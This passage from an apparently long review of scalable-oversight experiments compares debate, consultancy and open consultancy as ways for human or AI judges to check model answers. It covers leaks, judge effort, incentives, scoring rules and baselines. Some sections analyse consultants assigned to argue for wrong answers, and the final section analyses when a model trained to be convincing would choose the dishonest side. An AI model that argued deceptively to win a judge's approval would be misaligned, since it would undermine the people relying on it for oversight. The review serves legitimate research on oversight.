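Michael and colleagues allowed each judge only one question per story, which kept judges from bringing knowledge of the plot to a second question. The researchers also held off group discussion of a story until everyone had finished with it, so that nobody heard about a debate they had yet to judge.

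Judges can also use facts they learned about one claim to assess a related one. Carro and colleagues' judges ended up about as accurate on a related claim as on the one they had read about. The comparison is imprecise, but it gives no reason to treat related claims as independent. Rahman and colleagues' judges each assessed several claims about COVID-19, so they could have used facts from one debate in the next.

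The safest remedy is to show each person a single exchange, as Carro and colleagues did, but this requires many more participants. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507 verdicts, while Michael and colleagues got 413 verdicts from 19 people.

Using the same question in two conditions removes differences in difficulty, but the same judge must not see it twice. Michael and colleagues used the question about Pashkov in both a debate and a consultancy. The dishonest side began with almost the same two sentences each time, so a judge who had already seen that side lose the debate would have recognised the argument. The rule of one question per story prevented this.

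Bowman and colleagues used different questions with and without the model so that nobody could reuse an answer, but one set may have been easier by chance. Every participant also worked with the model first, which keeps practice from exaggerating the value of the model's help, though tiredness still could. These effects largely cancel out if half of the participants start with the model, half start alone, and each set of questions appears equally often in both conditions.

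### Telling judges whether they were right

Feedback after each answer can teach judges about the people or models they are judging, as well as about the subject. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, for example, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row was much less persuasive to students who had been told about its errors.

Bowman and colleagues gave feedback despite this risk because they wanted participants to try many strategies and see which worked. They expected the questions to be too varied for feedback to teach reusable facts. To check, they compared accuracy on the first and second halves of the questions that participants answered with the model. Accuracy rose by only 0.7% on average, and three of the eight participants did not improve.

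The comparison between halves is reassuring but imprecise. With eight people answering 50 questions in each half, chance could hide a true gain of five or six points. The comparison also can't detect anything participants learned in the first few questions and then used throughout. Feedback creates another problem, which Bowman and colleagues acknowledged. It tells people when their method has become reliable, but real overseers have to work that out for themselves.

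Michael and colleagues gave feedback for a different reason. They wanted to study how debate works between highly skilled people, and they could collect only a limited number of sessions in which to develop that skill. This is a good reason to train judges, but judges can be trained on separate questions and given no feedback during the main study. Bowman and colleagues planned a similar approach for later work, letting participants practise on another task.

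### Judges who secretly ask a chatbot

A judge who asks a chatbot for the answer loses the disadvantage the study depends on. In a study like Carro and colleagues', where several leading models could already answer most of the questions, a chatbot may give the judge almost as much knowledge as the debaters have. When the debate is about a hidden story, a chatbot that has never seen the story can still pick a winner from the debate, and the researchers then have an AI judge without realizing it.

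*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) ran a series of surveys with 250 online participants in total and found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few people, but the difference between the two sites is large enough to matter.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that earlier estimates ranged from 0% to 35%, based on people's own reports or on detection tools that often disagree. The new study surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and linked the submission records of 408 of them, all weekly ChatGPT users, to chat histories they had previously donated. AI-assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, but researchers routinely approved them. Chat histories are much better evidence than a survey, but people who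 donate them may have less to hide, and ChatGPT histories don't show the use of other chatbots. AI agents that complete studies without human involvement make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

Cheating on Prolific is probably too rare to explain Carro and colleagues' main result. If debate had no effect, about a third of the judges would have had to consult a chatbot that was right 90% of the time for accuracy to rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Judges in the consultancy condition came from the same site, and their accuracy did not rise. Cheating is a bigger concern for studies designed to detect a gain of three or four points, and for any study on Mechanical Turk.

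AI use is difficult to detect. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) reports a survey of 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Of these, 44 had noticed AI-written responses, and about 31 of them had taken precautions. The most common sign was a writing style that seemed typical of AI. Only five had used automated detectors, and nine knew because workers had told them. Writing style is even less useful as a sign in an oversight study, because a judge may submit only a probability.

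Carro and colleagues simply told participants not to use chatbots, books or the internet. Xu and Malkin found that countermeasures such as asking people not to use AI and disabling copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. They recommend recording keystrokes and including questions and instructions aimed at AI, such as an instruction that a chatbot would follow but a person would not. Keystrokes would reveal little about a judge who only moves a slider, so it helps to require a typed explanation of each verdict.

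In their second study, Recchia and colleagues also had participants record their screens as they did their research. A recording shows whether a person opened a chatbot on that computer, but not whether they used a phone. It may not show who is at the keyboard either, and at least one participant handed the task to someone else, which the rules allowed. In their first study, they also included a puzzle about pushing blocks around a grid, designed to be too hard for GPT-4. Models from 2026 can probably solve it. For a small study, the most reliable solution is probably to have judges work in a supervised room.

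### Two tests to run beforehand

Researchers can find many leaks before the main study by taking away the arguments and seeing whether people can still find the right answer. They show the question and the two options to people like the intended judges, under the same conditions. If nothing leaks, about half of the answers should be right. A score of q means that people effectively know the answers to a share

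2q − 1

of the questions and guess the rest.

Several published studies contain something close to this test.

| Study | Accuracy before any arguments | Share effectively known |
|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all experiments | 48.5% | 0% |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | 55% | 10% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 20% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61–63% | 22–26% |

No limit is established, but 60% is a sensible score at which to stop and repair the questions. At that level, a method that adds ten points to accuracy on the questions people couldn't already answer would add only eight overall. Five people each answering the same 40 questions would give 200 judgements. If these are independent, a question set with no leaks will reach 60% by chance less than 1% of the time, while a set on which people's true accuracy is 65% will reach it about 94% of the time.

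By this standard, Khan and colleagues' questions would have needed review, even though their results after debate were far above 60%. A higher score is acceptable in a study of people's existing beliefs, like Rahman and colleagues', as long as it measures each judge's change from the starting point. The researchers should also check individual questions, because an average of 50% can include some obvious questions and others whose wrong option looks better. A question that all five people get right should be reviewed, though guessing alone will produce this result on about one question in 32. The people who take the test can't serve as judges later.

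The second test checks whether the honest side can be identified without the meaning of the arguments. A simple classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, receives only surface features such as length, punctuation, number of quotations, speaking order and writing time. It learns to identify the honest side from one set of debates, then guesses which side is honest in debates about other questions. If it is right on 60% or more of 200 new debates, the researchers should stop and find out which feature it used. AI debaters can easily produce enough debates for this test. Studies with human debaters may have too few, so a person can instead guess which side is honest after reading the arguments with all names, facts and quotations blanked out.

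The classifier can score well even when the setup leaks nothing. The honest side may use more quotations because the story contains more evidence for its answer, and judges should be able to take that into account. If the score falls to about 50% when researchers remove the number of quotations from the classifier's inputs, they can check whether those quotations support the honest side's case. A difference in length or punctuation can't be justified this way.

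Classifiers can also find patterns that a judge would need many debates to notice. In all ten of Carro and colleagues' topics, the true position is that scientists have achieved something or are making progress, and the false one is that they haven't or can't. Someone who always chose the more optimistic position would be right every time. Their judges saw only one topic each, so they couldn't discover this, and few of them seem to have guessed that way, since their starting scores were low. But judges who saw several of these topics and received feedback could learn the pattern quickly. Researchers who wanted to reuse the questions with such judges would first need to add topics on which the pessimistic position is true.

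## Do the judges have a reason to try hard?

When judges can't get the answer any other way, they have to work it out from the arguments, which takes effort. A judge who skims two statements and picks one will be right about half the time. If many judges do this, a good oversight method will look useless. Low effort can also make two equally good methods appear to differ.

### What careless judging does to a comparison

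Suppose that judges pay attention on a share e of questions and guess between two answers on the rest. If they are right on a share A of the questions they attend to, the study will record an accuracy of

eA + (1 − e)/2.

Suppose judges try on a fraction e of their judgements and guess on the rest. If e is the same under both methods, the measured difference in accuracy between the methods is e times the true difference. With e = 0.7, a ten-point advantage shrinks to seven points, and detecting it takes about twice as many judgements.

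The problem is worse if one method puts judges off more than the other. Suppose attentive judges would score 84% with debate and 74% with consultancy. If judges follow only 60% of the debates, because there are two sides to read, but 90% of the consultancies, and guess between two answers in the rest, the study would record 70.4% for debate and 71.6% for consultancy. Debate's ten-point advantage would disappear.

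Something like this may have happened in the one-turn experiment by Parrish and colleagues. Some workers saw the story and quotations, and others also saw two written arguments of up to 500 characters each, which at full length take about 40 seconds to read at an ordinary speed. The median worker spent only three seconds longer with the arguments than without them (57 seconds compared with 54), and most answered before the 90-second limit. They must have skimmed the arguments or spent less time on the story and quotations. More careful reading might not have helped, since workers who said in a follow-up survey that they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they had ignored them.

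A judge who can see which answer the AI prefers can save effort by accepting it. In open consultancy with a model that is right 75% of the time, a judge who does this scores 75%, while a judge who guesses after a debate scores 50%. If attentive judges would score 80% with either method and 30% of judgements are careless, open consultancy will score 78.5% and debate 71%, a 7.5-point gap caused entirely by careless judging.

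### Stopping after one round

Michael and colleagues tried to make judges weigh the value of another round against its cost. Their judge score, log₂(p) − 0.05t, rises with the final probability p on the correct answer and falls by 0.05 points for each extra round. Leaving out the penalty for length, a well-calibrated judge who ends with confidence c in one of the answers will score on average

c log₂(c) + (1 − c) log₂(1 − c).

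A calibrated judge's expected score is −0.72 at 80% confidence and −0.47 at 90%. Moving from 80% to 90% is therefore worth about 0.25 points, which equals the penalty for five more rounds. The judge doesn't have to know which answer the extra rounds will favor. A calibrated judge at 80% who expects to end at 90% confidence in one answer or the other should expect to become surer of the same answer seven times in eight and to switch once in eight.

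Judges often stopped early anyway. In a quarter of the debates they judged wrongly, they stopped after the first round, when neither debater had replied to the other because the opening statements were written simultaneously. In another 8%, the judge changed sides and ended the debate at once, so nobody could answer the new reasoning. If all of these debates, about eight in total, had been judged correctly, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 89%. That is an upper limit, because some of these judges would still have been wrong after five rounds. To show that stopping early causes mistakes, one would also have to know how many of the correctly judged debates ended just as early.

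Michael and colleagues set the penalty for each round at 0.05 because a judge who was 90% confident would recover it by gaining only two more percentage points. They suspect that judges still stopped early because another round took time and effort, which the score didn't count. The penalty is also harder for undecided judges to recover. A round that moves a judge from 50% to 60% is worth only 0.03 points, and the judge would have to reach about 63% to break even. One piece of advice from the team's feedback sessions was to consider ending a session with low confidence if the AI was uninformative. This advice helps a judge's score, but it means that some low accuracy reflects a sensible decision to give up.

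The scores suggest that judges weren't maximising them. In three of the four settings, the average was below −1, the score a judge would get by staying at 50% and stopping immediately. In consultancies with human consultants, the average was −1.24, although judges were right 74% of the time. A judge with that accuracy who reported 74% confidence every time would have averaged −0.83 before the length penalty. The penalty explains about half of the difference, and misplaced confidence explains the rest. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses 6.6 points, which is more than the penalty for 130 extra rounds.

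To keep judges from stopping early, Michael and colleagues suggest either requiring one more round after the opening and after any change of mind, or raising the reward for being right. Khan and colleagues fixed every exchange at three rounds, which prevents judges from leaving early but not from skimming.

### What the studies paid

| Study | Basic pay | Reward for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | $0.15 a question | $0.40 per correct answer |
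| Bowman and colleagues | At least $20 an hour | None |
| Michael and colleagues | Hourly, whatever the score | A place on a leaderboard |
| Khan and colleagues | $35 an hour | None |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 1 | £18.16 for about an hour | £6 if the judge's strategy improved an AI |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2, first wave | $17.50 a question | None, but $100 for written reasoning |
| Recchia and colleagues, Study 2, second wave | $17.50 a question, plus $20 | $15 per correct answer |

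Comparing accuracy across the rows would reveal little about the effect of pay, because the tasks and judges also differ. A more useful question is what a judge in each study stood to gain by trying harder.

Hourly pay gives judges no financial reason to try hard, but also none to rush. This can work with people who care about the job. Bowman and colleagues say that all their participants made a serious effort, citing several pages of questions and comments from each. Effort is easier to confirm with ten people than with several hundred strangers.

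Parrish and colleagues kept the basic pay low and the bonus high to discourage guessing, but a guesser could still expect most of the bonus that a careful worker would earn. By their own estimate, a worker who took 90 seconds per question and was right 65% of the time would earn $16.40 an hour, or 41 cents a question. A worker who guessed would be right half of the time and earn 35 cents. The careful worker therefore got six cents for more than a minute of extra effort, a rate of less than $3 an hour, and the guesser could go straight on to the next question.

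The $15 bonus that Recchia and colleagues offered for each correct answer also gave participants little reason to do research. The AI was right 75% of the time, so a participant who always accepted its answers would earn an average of $11.25 a question. One whose research raised their accuracy to 85% would earn $12.75. The extra $1.50 for about 20 minutes of research works out to $4.50 an hour. Whenever the AI is usually right, a bonus for correct answers mostly rewards agreeing with it. Researchers could fix this by choosing questions that the AI gets wrong half of the time, but then judges would no longer face an AI that usually deserves trust.

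### Two attempts to change the incentive

Of these teams, only Recchia and colleagues varied the incentive. In their first study, they told a random half of the 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus. After the study, GPT-3.5 would read each participant's conversations and try to imitate that person's way of questioning on 72 new questions. If its accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, the participant would get the bonus. Nobody earned it, though one person's conversations brought the model to 84.9%.

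Knowing about the money had no significant effect on participants' accuracy or the probabilities they gave. Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, but the incentive was weak. The payment would come a month or two later, if at all, and it depended on how well an AI could copy the participant's method. Participants could not tell whether more effort would win it. With about 384 answers in each half, the study could also have missed a real effect of five or six points. The result is therefore weak evidence about how a direct payment for correct answers would affect participants.

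The second study paid for correct answers, but only in its second wave, when participants earned roughly $500 each in bonuses. In both waves, a random half of the participants received AI-written guidelines for checking the AI's answers. Those without guidelines scored 74% in both waves, while those with guidelines scored 72% in the first and 75% in the second. The bonuses may have offset any harm from the guidelines, but these scores don't establish that.

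The design can't support that conclusion, because the team changed several other things between the waves:

- First-wave participants who reached an answer early had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking the AI's other claims. Second-wave participants could stop, or take longer than 20 minutes.
- Explaining one's reasoning was optional in the first wave and compulsory in the second.
- First-wave participants set their timer before they opened the question. Second-wave participants set it after they had read the AI's answer and any guidelines.

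The timer alone might explain the pattern. In the first wave, reading the guidelines used up research time that the other group kept, but in the second wave it didn't. The waves also contained different people, 67 in the first and 39 in the second, and a three-point change between groups of this size could be due to chance.

The bonus doesn't seem to have greatly increased participants' effort in the second wave. Few went beyond 20 minutes, although they were free to do so and had $15 at stake. They also still became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Paying people may not be enough to remove confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

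To measure the effect of money, a team has to randomise the bonus within a single wave and give everyone the same instructions. The first study did this, but its incentive was poor, and the second study had a better incentive but did not use this design.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A bonus for correct answers also gives judges no financial reason to report their confidence accurately, which is a problem if researchers want to measure it. Under the 50% threshold that Recchia and colleagues used, a judge who believes an answer is 70% likely to be correct earns the same on average by reporting 51%, 70% or 99%.

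A proper scoring rule removes this freedom. The table shows this judge's average reward under a one-dollar bonus, the logarithmic score without its length penalty, and a common version of the quadratic score, 1 − (1 − p)².

| Probability reported | $1 if the right answer gets more than 50% | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $0.70 | 0.75 | −0.99 |
| 70% (the judge's real belief) | $0.70 | 0.79 | −0.88 |
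| 99% | $0.70 | 0.71 | −2.00 |

Michael and colleagues prove that honesty is the best policy under their score. If a judge believes q and reports p, the average loss compared with reporting q is

q log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The length penalty doesn't affect the proof, because the penalty is the same whatever the judge reports at the end.

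The proof assumes that judges want the highest possible average score. That may not hold with a leaderboard, because a judge who cares only about coming first may do better by exaggerating their confidence and hoping for a lucky run. Michael and colleagues ranked people by their average over many debates, which reduces the effect of luck. If the score is converted into money, a judge who dislikes risk will report a probability closer to 50% than they believe, because that makes the payment more predictable.

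Judges also have to understand the scoring rule. Khan and colleagues showed judges a quadratic score alongside the correct answers during training, but the judges found it confusing, and many believed they could maximise it by being as confident as possible every time. The mistake is natural, because a judge who is 70% sure and reports 99% gets a better score than an honest judge on seven questions in ten, and can easily put the heavy losses on the other three down to bad luck. The quadratic score also penalises exaggeration only lightly, as the table shows.

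Khan and colleagues removed the score, told judges to aim for well-calibrated confidence, and had them spend one to two paid hours on a calibration game from the forecasting site Metaculus. In the main experiment, judges tended to be slightly underconfident after debates. When they gave an answer at least 75% in debates they only read, they were right 94% of the time. The study had no untrained group for comparison, so the training may not explain this, but judges evidently can give useful probabilities without being paid for them. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues also told participants that "a confident wrong answer is much worse" than an uncertain one.

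Paying judges to report honest probabilities can weaken their incentive to work hard. If research takes a calibrated judge from 50% to 80% confidence, a payment of $15 per correct answer raises the judge's average earnings by $4.50. A quadratic score that pays at most $15 raises them by only $1.35, because a judge who knows nothing and honestly reports 50% already earns $11.25. If a study's main result is accuracy, a simple bonus with separate calibration training is probably the better choice. If the main result is the judges' probabilities, a proper score such as the quadratic one is worth explaining, and a pilot should check that judges understand why exaggerating their confidence would lower their average earnings.

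### Checking that judges did the work

Most teams rely on checks as well as pay. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues replaced anyone who averaged less than two minutes a question or wrongly answered more than three comprehension questions about the instructions. Two minutes is a low bar, given that the instructions said spending more than ten minutes on a question was fine and the researchers worried that even the median of about seven was too short.

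A minimum time catches judges who can't have read the material. Sessions in Michael and colleagues' study averaged about 1,000 words, which take two and a half minutes to read even at 400 words a minute. But meeting the minimum doesn't show that a judge was thinking. In Parrish and colleagues' experiment, workers who took longer on average were no more accurate, and in pilots, time limits between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference.

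Minimum reading times can also bias a comparison. If debates take longer to read than consultancies, a single minimum for both will be too lenient for debates. A higher minimum for debates may exclude more judges from that group and leave only the most motivated. Researchers should therefore set each minimum by the length of the text and report how many judges they excluded under each method.

Easy items, like those in the pretest described earlier, measure attention more directly when researchers mix them in with the real ones. If judges always get an easy item right when they pay attention and guess between two answers when they don't, a score of q implies that they paid attention to a share 2q − 1 of the easy items. A score of 90% would mean that they paid attention to 80% of the items, and a study would measure only about four-fifths of any real difference. If judges score 95% on easy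 consultancies and 85% on easy debates, they paid attention to 90% of the consultancies but only 70% of the debates, and the researchers know that the comparison is unfair to debate before they look at the main results.

Asking judges for written reasons also helps. Khan and colleagues required one with every judgement. A reason that mentions nothing either debater wrote is a warning sign of low effort. Reasons are most useful when judges have to name the losing side's strongest point, because someone who read only one speech can't do that.

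None of these checks works if the person judging is not the person the researchers chose. Recchia and colleagues chose freelancers who had satisfactorily completed a short trial of the task, but someone else stood in for one of them, and that substitute may never have taken the trial or been promised any of the bonus. It is simpler to forbid substitution and let people who no longer want the work withdraw with pay for what they have done.

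Tiredness is a smaller worry in short tasks. Parrish and colleagues' workers became about four points more accurate between their first ten questions and their last ten, so practice outweighed any fatigue. But each of those questions took about a minute. Recchia and colleagues used 48 questions, which at 20 minutes each add up to 16 hours. They spread the work over several weeks and randomised the question order for each person. Randomising keeps tiredness from affecting the same questions every time, but it can't stop people from trying less hard towards the end. Comparing accuracy on easy items early and late in the study would reveal such a drop in effort.

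Researchers can test in a pilot whether a bonus is worth its cost by offering it to a random half of the judges and comparing the two halves on the same easy exchanges. If poor attention holds judges to 85% without the bonus and the bonus raises their score to 95%, about 140 independent judgements in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

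## What should the oversight method be compared with?

The same result can make an oversight method look useful or useless, depending on what the method is compared with. For example, judges in Carro and colleagues' study were right 57.6% of the time after a debate.

| Compared with | Accuracy | Apparent benefit of debate |
|---|---|---|
| The same judges before the debate | 41.3% | 16 points |
| Guessing | 50% | 8 points |
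| Other judges after consultancy | 48.8% | 9 points |
| Leading AI models answering alone | 85–93% | −27 to −35 points |

Comparing judges' final scores with their initial ones shows whether their accuracy improved, but this group started below chance and had more room to improve. The consultancy group started ten points higher, at 51.3%, so comparing only the two groups' final scores ignores that difference. A person who copied the answers of any of the AI models would have easily outscored the judges without doing any oversight.

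A baseline is the condition that researchers compare a method with. Most of the disagreement over whether debate works is about which baseline it has to beat.

### The judge alone

The simplest baseline is the same kind of judge answering without help. Comparing against it shows whether the method leaves people better informed, but it can be too easy to beat. If the questions are about a story the judge can't see, a judge without help has to guess, so almost any genuine quotation from the story will help. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) calls this the weak baseline problem. The judge of a debate has more information than the judge alone, and it isn't obvious how to adjust for that.

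Kenton and colleagues show how much this matters. They used language models as judges on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each.

| Type of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Text hidden from the judge | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, nothing hidden | Better | Small gain or none for mid-strength judges; worse for the weakest and the strongest |
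| Questions with images, nothing hidden | Better | No clear difference |

The right-hand column suggests that debate mainly helps when the debaters can pass on information the judge hasn't seen. Even then, judges who could read the whole text did best. If a paper reported only the middle column, debate would appear to work everywhere.

Real overseers can usually look things up, so a fair judge-only baseline often includes a search engine. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiments, even the unaided raters could search the web. Raters relied too much on an AI assistant that gave its verdict, reasoning and confidence. An assistant that showed only search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. When raters had this second kind of help on the sentences where the AI was unsure, the combination of people and AI reached 91.3%, compared with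 89.3% without the help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

Once the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and the assistants that revealed more made them less accurate. Researchers therefore have to measure unaided and assisted scores at the same time, with equally practised people.

### Why the consultant is wrong half of the time

If judges do better with a debate than alone, that doesn't show that two debaters are needed, because a single adviser might have helped just as much. Consultancy tests this by giving the judge one adviser, the consultant. The consultant defends the right answer exactly half of the time, so researchers see as many dishonest cases as honest ones. If it defended the right answer 90% of the time, only 20 of 200 consultancies would be dishonest, instead of 100.

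The even split also stops judges from raising their scores by deferring to the consultant. In a reply to Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024), a researcher who had worked on the debate and consultancy experiments explained that if judges could score 90% just by deferring to a good model, their scores wouldn't be comparable with those of debate judges. Differences between methods would also be harder to see, because a judge who starts at 90% has only 0.47 bits of uncertainty to remove, compared with one bit for a judge who starts at 50%. The researcher added that nobody meant to use a consultant that argues for the wrong answer half the time to answer questions in practice.

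Consultancy can leave judges less accurate than no help at all. If a method beats it by nine points, part of that gap may exist only because the consultant misled the judges. On Kenton and colleagues' questions with images, debate beat consultancy but not the judge alone, so consultancy had probably made the judge less accurate. Kenton and colleagues also call consultancy a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that beating it may only show that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half of the time. A study that uses consultancy therefore also needs a group of unaided judges.

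### When the model is usually right

A more basic objection is that real models are wrong less than half of the time. When Kenton and colleagues' strongest model could choose its side, it chose correctly on 88% of the questions about hidden texts, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. A judge who always accepted its answer would have been right equally often. If an oversight method is less accurate than simply accepting the model's answers, its users need some other reason to adopt it.

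The model alone is often a hard baseline to beat. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave people questions on which GPT-5 mini had low confidence. Showing them the model's two likeliest answers, each with an explanation, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%. Most of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, the help made no significant difference.

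Recchia and colleagues, who doubted some of the gains in Bowman and colleagues' study, designed their first experiment to see whether people talking to a model could beat the model itself. For each of four questions, the 192 participants gave a probability, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and gave a new one. The instructions suggested ways to cross-examine the model, such as asking about each answer separately. Half of the participants began by reading two model-written arguments, one for each answer.

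| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before the conversation | 55% |
| Participants after the conversation | 71% |
| – those who had not read both arguments | 69% |
| – those who had read both arguments | 73% |
| Model, asked directly | 75% |

People who talked to the model scored 16 points higher than people alone but four points lower than they would have by simply deferring to the model, so whether the method succeeded depends on the comparison. The four-point shortfall was statistically significant, though for the participants who had read both arguments, the difference from the model could easily be due to chance.

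Participants rejected the model's wrong answers in 72 of 192 cases, but their overall score implies that they also rejected its right answers in about 100 of 576. If judges accept a share a of the model's right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, and the model is right on a share m of two-choice questions, their accuracy is

ma + (1 − m)(1 − b).

Here a was about 82% and b was 62.5%. If participants had judged a model that was right half the time in the same way, they would have scored about 60%, ten points better than deference. At these rates, judges beat deference whenever the model is right on fewer than about 68% of questions. People would probably trust a worse model less, so the exact figure matters little. But the choice of questions alone can determine whether the same judging skill counts as a success.

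### Both arguments without an exchange

Reading both arguments made participants significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no significant advantage overall. It also made them move less towards the model's answer. The model was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a gain on those questions added only a quarter of its size to the overall score. If the model had been wrong half of the time, the same gain would have added twice as much. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs repeating.

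Xu and colleagues' participants also saw two answers with explanations, but this did not clearly help them when the model was wrong. One possible reason is that many of their questions had more than two possible answers, so both suggestions could be wrong, whereas Recchia and colleagues' questions had only two, so one of the arguments always supported the right answer.

Showing judges both arguments without replies is a useful baseline for debate, because it separates the value of hearing two sides from the value of their exchange. Recchia and colleagues note that a 2024 study by Arnesen and colleagues used a similar condition, in which two consultants never respond to each other, and found that it was the strongest baseline. None of the main studies that report a benefit from debate with human judges has included this baseline.

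### Research that confirms the wrong answer

Recchia and colleagues' second experiment gave people much more information. For each of 48 questions, the 106 freelancers gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, and gave a third after about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

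About half of them also had GPT-4's guidance for checking its own answer. One question asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed only in using *klaku* or *krixa*, and the AI reasoned that the first means to cry and the second to scream. The guidance included looking up both words, which would be enough to answer the question, and four less important points.

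Participants with the guidance scored 73% and those without it 74%, both below the AI's 75%. Law and surgery experts and a Lojban expert later reviewed the guidance for the questions the AI had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues report that these experts judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Another reason for the result seems to be confirmation bias, which affects what people look for, how they interpret unclear evidence and what they remember. Participants had seen the AI's answer before they began their research, and on average the research made them more confident in it even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing against it, and one wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

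Finding no mistake is weak evidence that an answer is right, unless the search would probably have exposed a mistake if there were one. Suppose that a search exposes 30% of the AI's wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts 75% confident that an answer is right should move only to 81% if they find no problem, and to zero if they find a mistake. Averaged over all the wrong answers, confidence should fall from 75% to about 57%, but it rose.

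Bias may not be the whole explanation. The AI might have gone wrong on the questions where the easiest sources to find are misleading, and those sources would mislead an unbiased reader too. Participants also moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right, so they weren't believing everything it said. Researchers could separate bias from the effect of misleading sources by comparing people who had and hadn't seen the AI's answer on the twelve questions it got wrong.

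Debate may raise the confidence of mistaken judges less than consultancy does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, mainstream judges who stayed wrong became 20.0% more confident after consultancy and 9.9% more confident after debate.

### What ten people without AI revealed

The ten people who researched the same questions without seeing any AI answers also scored 73%, which suggests that research alone would have worked about as well as research plus the AI's advice. Without this group, the experiment would have looked more encouraging, because the odds that the main participants gave to the right answer roughly tripled between their first and last estimates. A reader could easily have credited much of this to the AI and concluded that its advice plus some research brings laypeople almost up to its level.

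The group was small, and the study did not assign people to it at random. Its true average could plausibly be anywhere from the mid-60s to the low 80s. Scores also varied more in this group, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 4 to 6 in the groups that saw the AI's answers. Two of the ten did better than all 106 main participants, and two did worse than almost all of them. The AI's answers seem to have moved people's scores towards 75%, the score someone would get by accepting every answer. That helps people who are weak at research and holds back those who are strong, an effect the averages alone do not show.

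Overseers will often know or be able to guess a model's answer before they begin to check it. Recchia and colleagues call this implicit consultancy and suggest testing methods on judges who have already seen the model's answer. Most debate experiments avoid the problem by not telling judges which side the model prefers. A method that works only under that condition could fail when an overseer already knows the model's answer.

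### Debate against open consultancy

Open consultancy is the natural baseline for a model that is usually right, because the consultant defends the answer it chooses. To compare it with open debate, Kenton and colleagues sorted their existing sessions by whether a model had been assigned the answer it would have chosen. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate overall with open consultancy. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either method, and weaker judges did better with open consultancy.

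Judges found a consultant about equally convincing whether it had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When they watched a debate instead, they were somewhat less accurate if the model had chosen correctly and much more accurate if it hadn't. Because mistakes are rare, debate can have lower overall accuracy even though it is better at catching them.

Elasky and colleagues made catching mistakes part of their measure. In their version of debate, one model proposes a solution, and a critic decides whether to agree with it. In open consultancy, the same model proposes and defends its solution without a critic. The judge, a weaker model, then decides whether the solution is correct. If 74% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves everything is 74% accurate but catches no mistakes. Instead of accuracy, the researchers used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect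 solutions and averages the two scores. That judge would get about 43% on this measure.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models, though one of these gains fell to 7 points with simpler instructions. In these three pairs, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The other two pairs showed no benefit. Their critics were no better than the judge at spotting errors, and their judges stopped checking for themselves once they had a critic's input. In one of these pairs, the judge's own checking was part of 82% of correct verdicts after consultancy and 31% after debate.

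In a further comparison, judges who saw only the proposed solution and the critic's opening statement did as well as those who saw the full debate. The gains therefore came from having a critic, and the later replies added nothing measurable. Adding a second consultant to match debate's extra computing did not close the gap on the programming problems.

These judges were all AI models. When Recchia and colleagues reviewed the field, they knew of no public test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model. The later debate experiments with human judges covered here still used a consultant with an assigned side.

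### A consultant trained to persuade

Roger's original version of open consultancy is harder to beat than the one these studies used. In the original, the model picks a side and argues for it, the judge estimates the probability that this side is correct, and that probability becomes the model's reward in training. After training, people take the side the model picks as the answer.

Roger argues that letting the model choose which side to argue can work even if the model would prefer to deceive people. Suppose that on some question the best honest argument would make the judge 70% confident, and the best dishonest argument 60%. A model trained to be as convincing as possible would choose the honest side every time. In ordinary consultancy, where the side is assigned at random, the judge would believe whichever argument it heard and be right half the time. But if the best dishonest argument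 could make the judge 75% confident, the same model would always choose the dishonest side, and ordinary consultancy would be safer.

The trained consultant could even beat debate when judges are erratic. In one of Roger's examples, honest arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to each argument is mostly random. If an honest argument is one fifth of a standard deviation more convincing on average, a judge who compares one argument from each side picks the honest one only about 56% of the time. A consultant that has learned these averages but can't predict the judge's individual reactions would still always do best by being honest.

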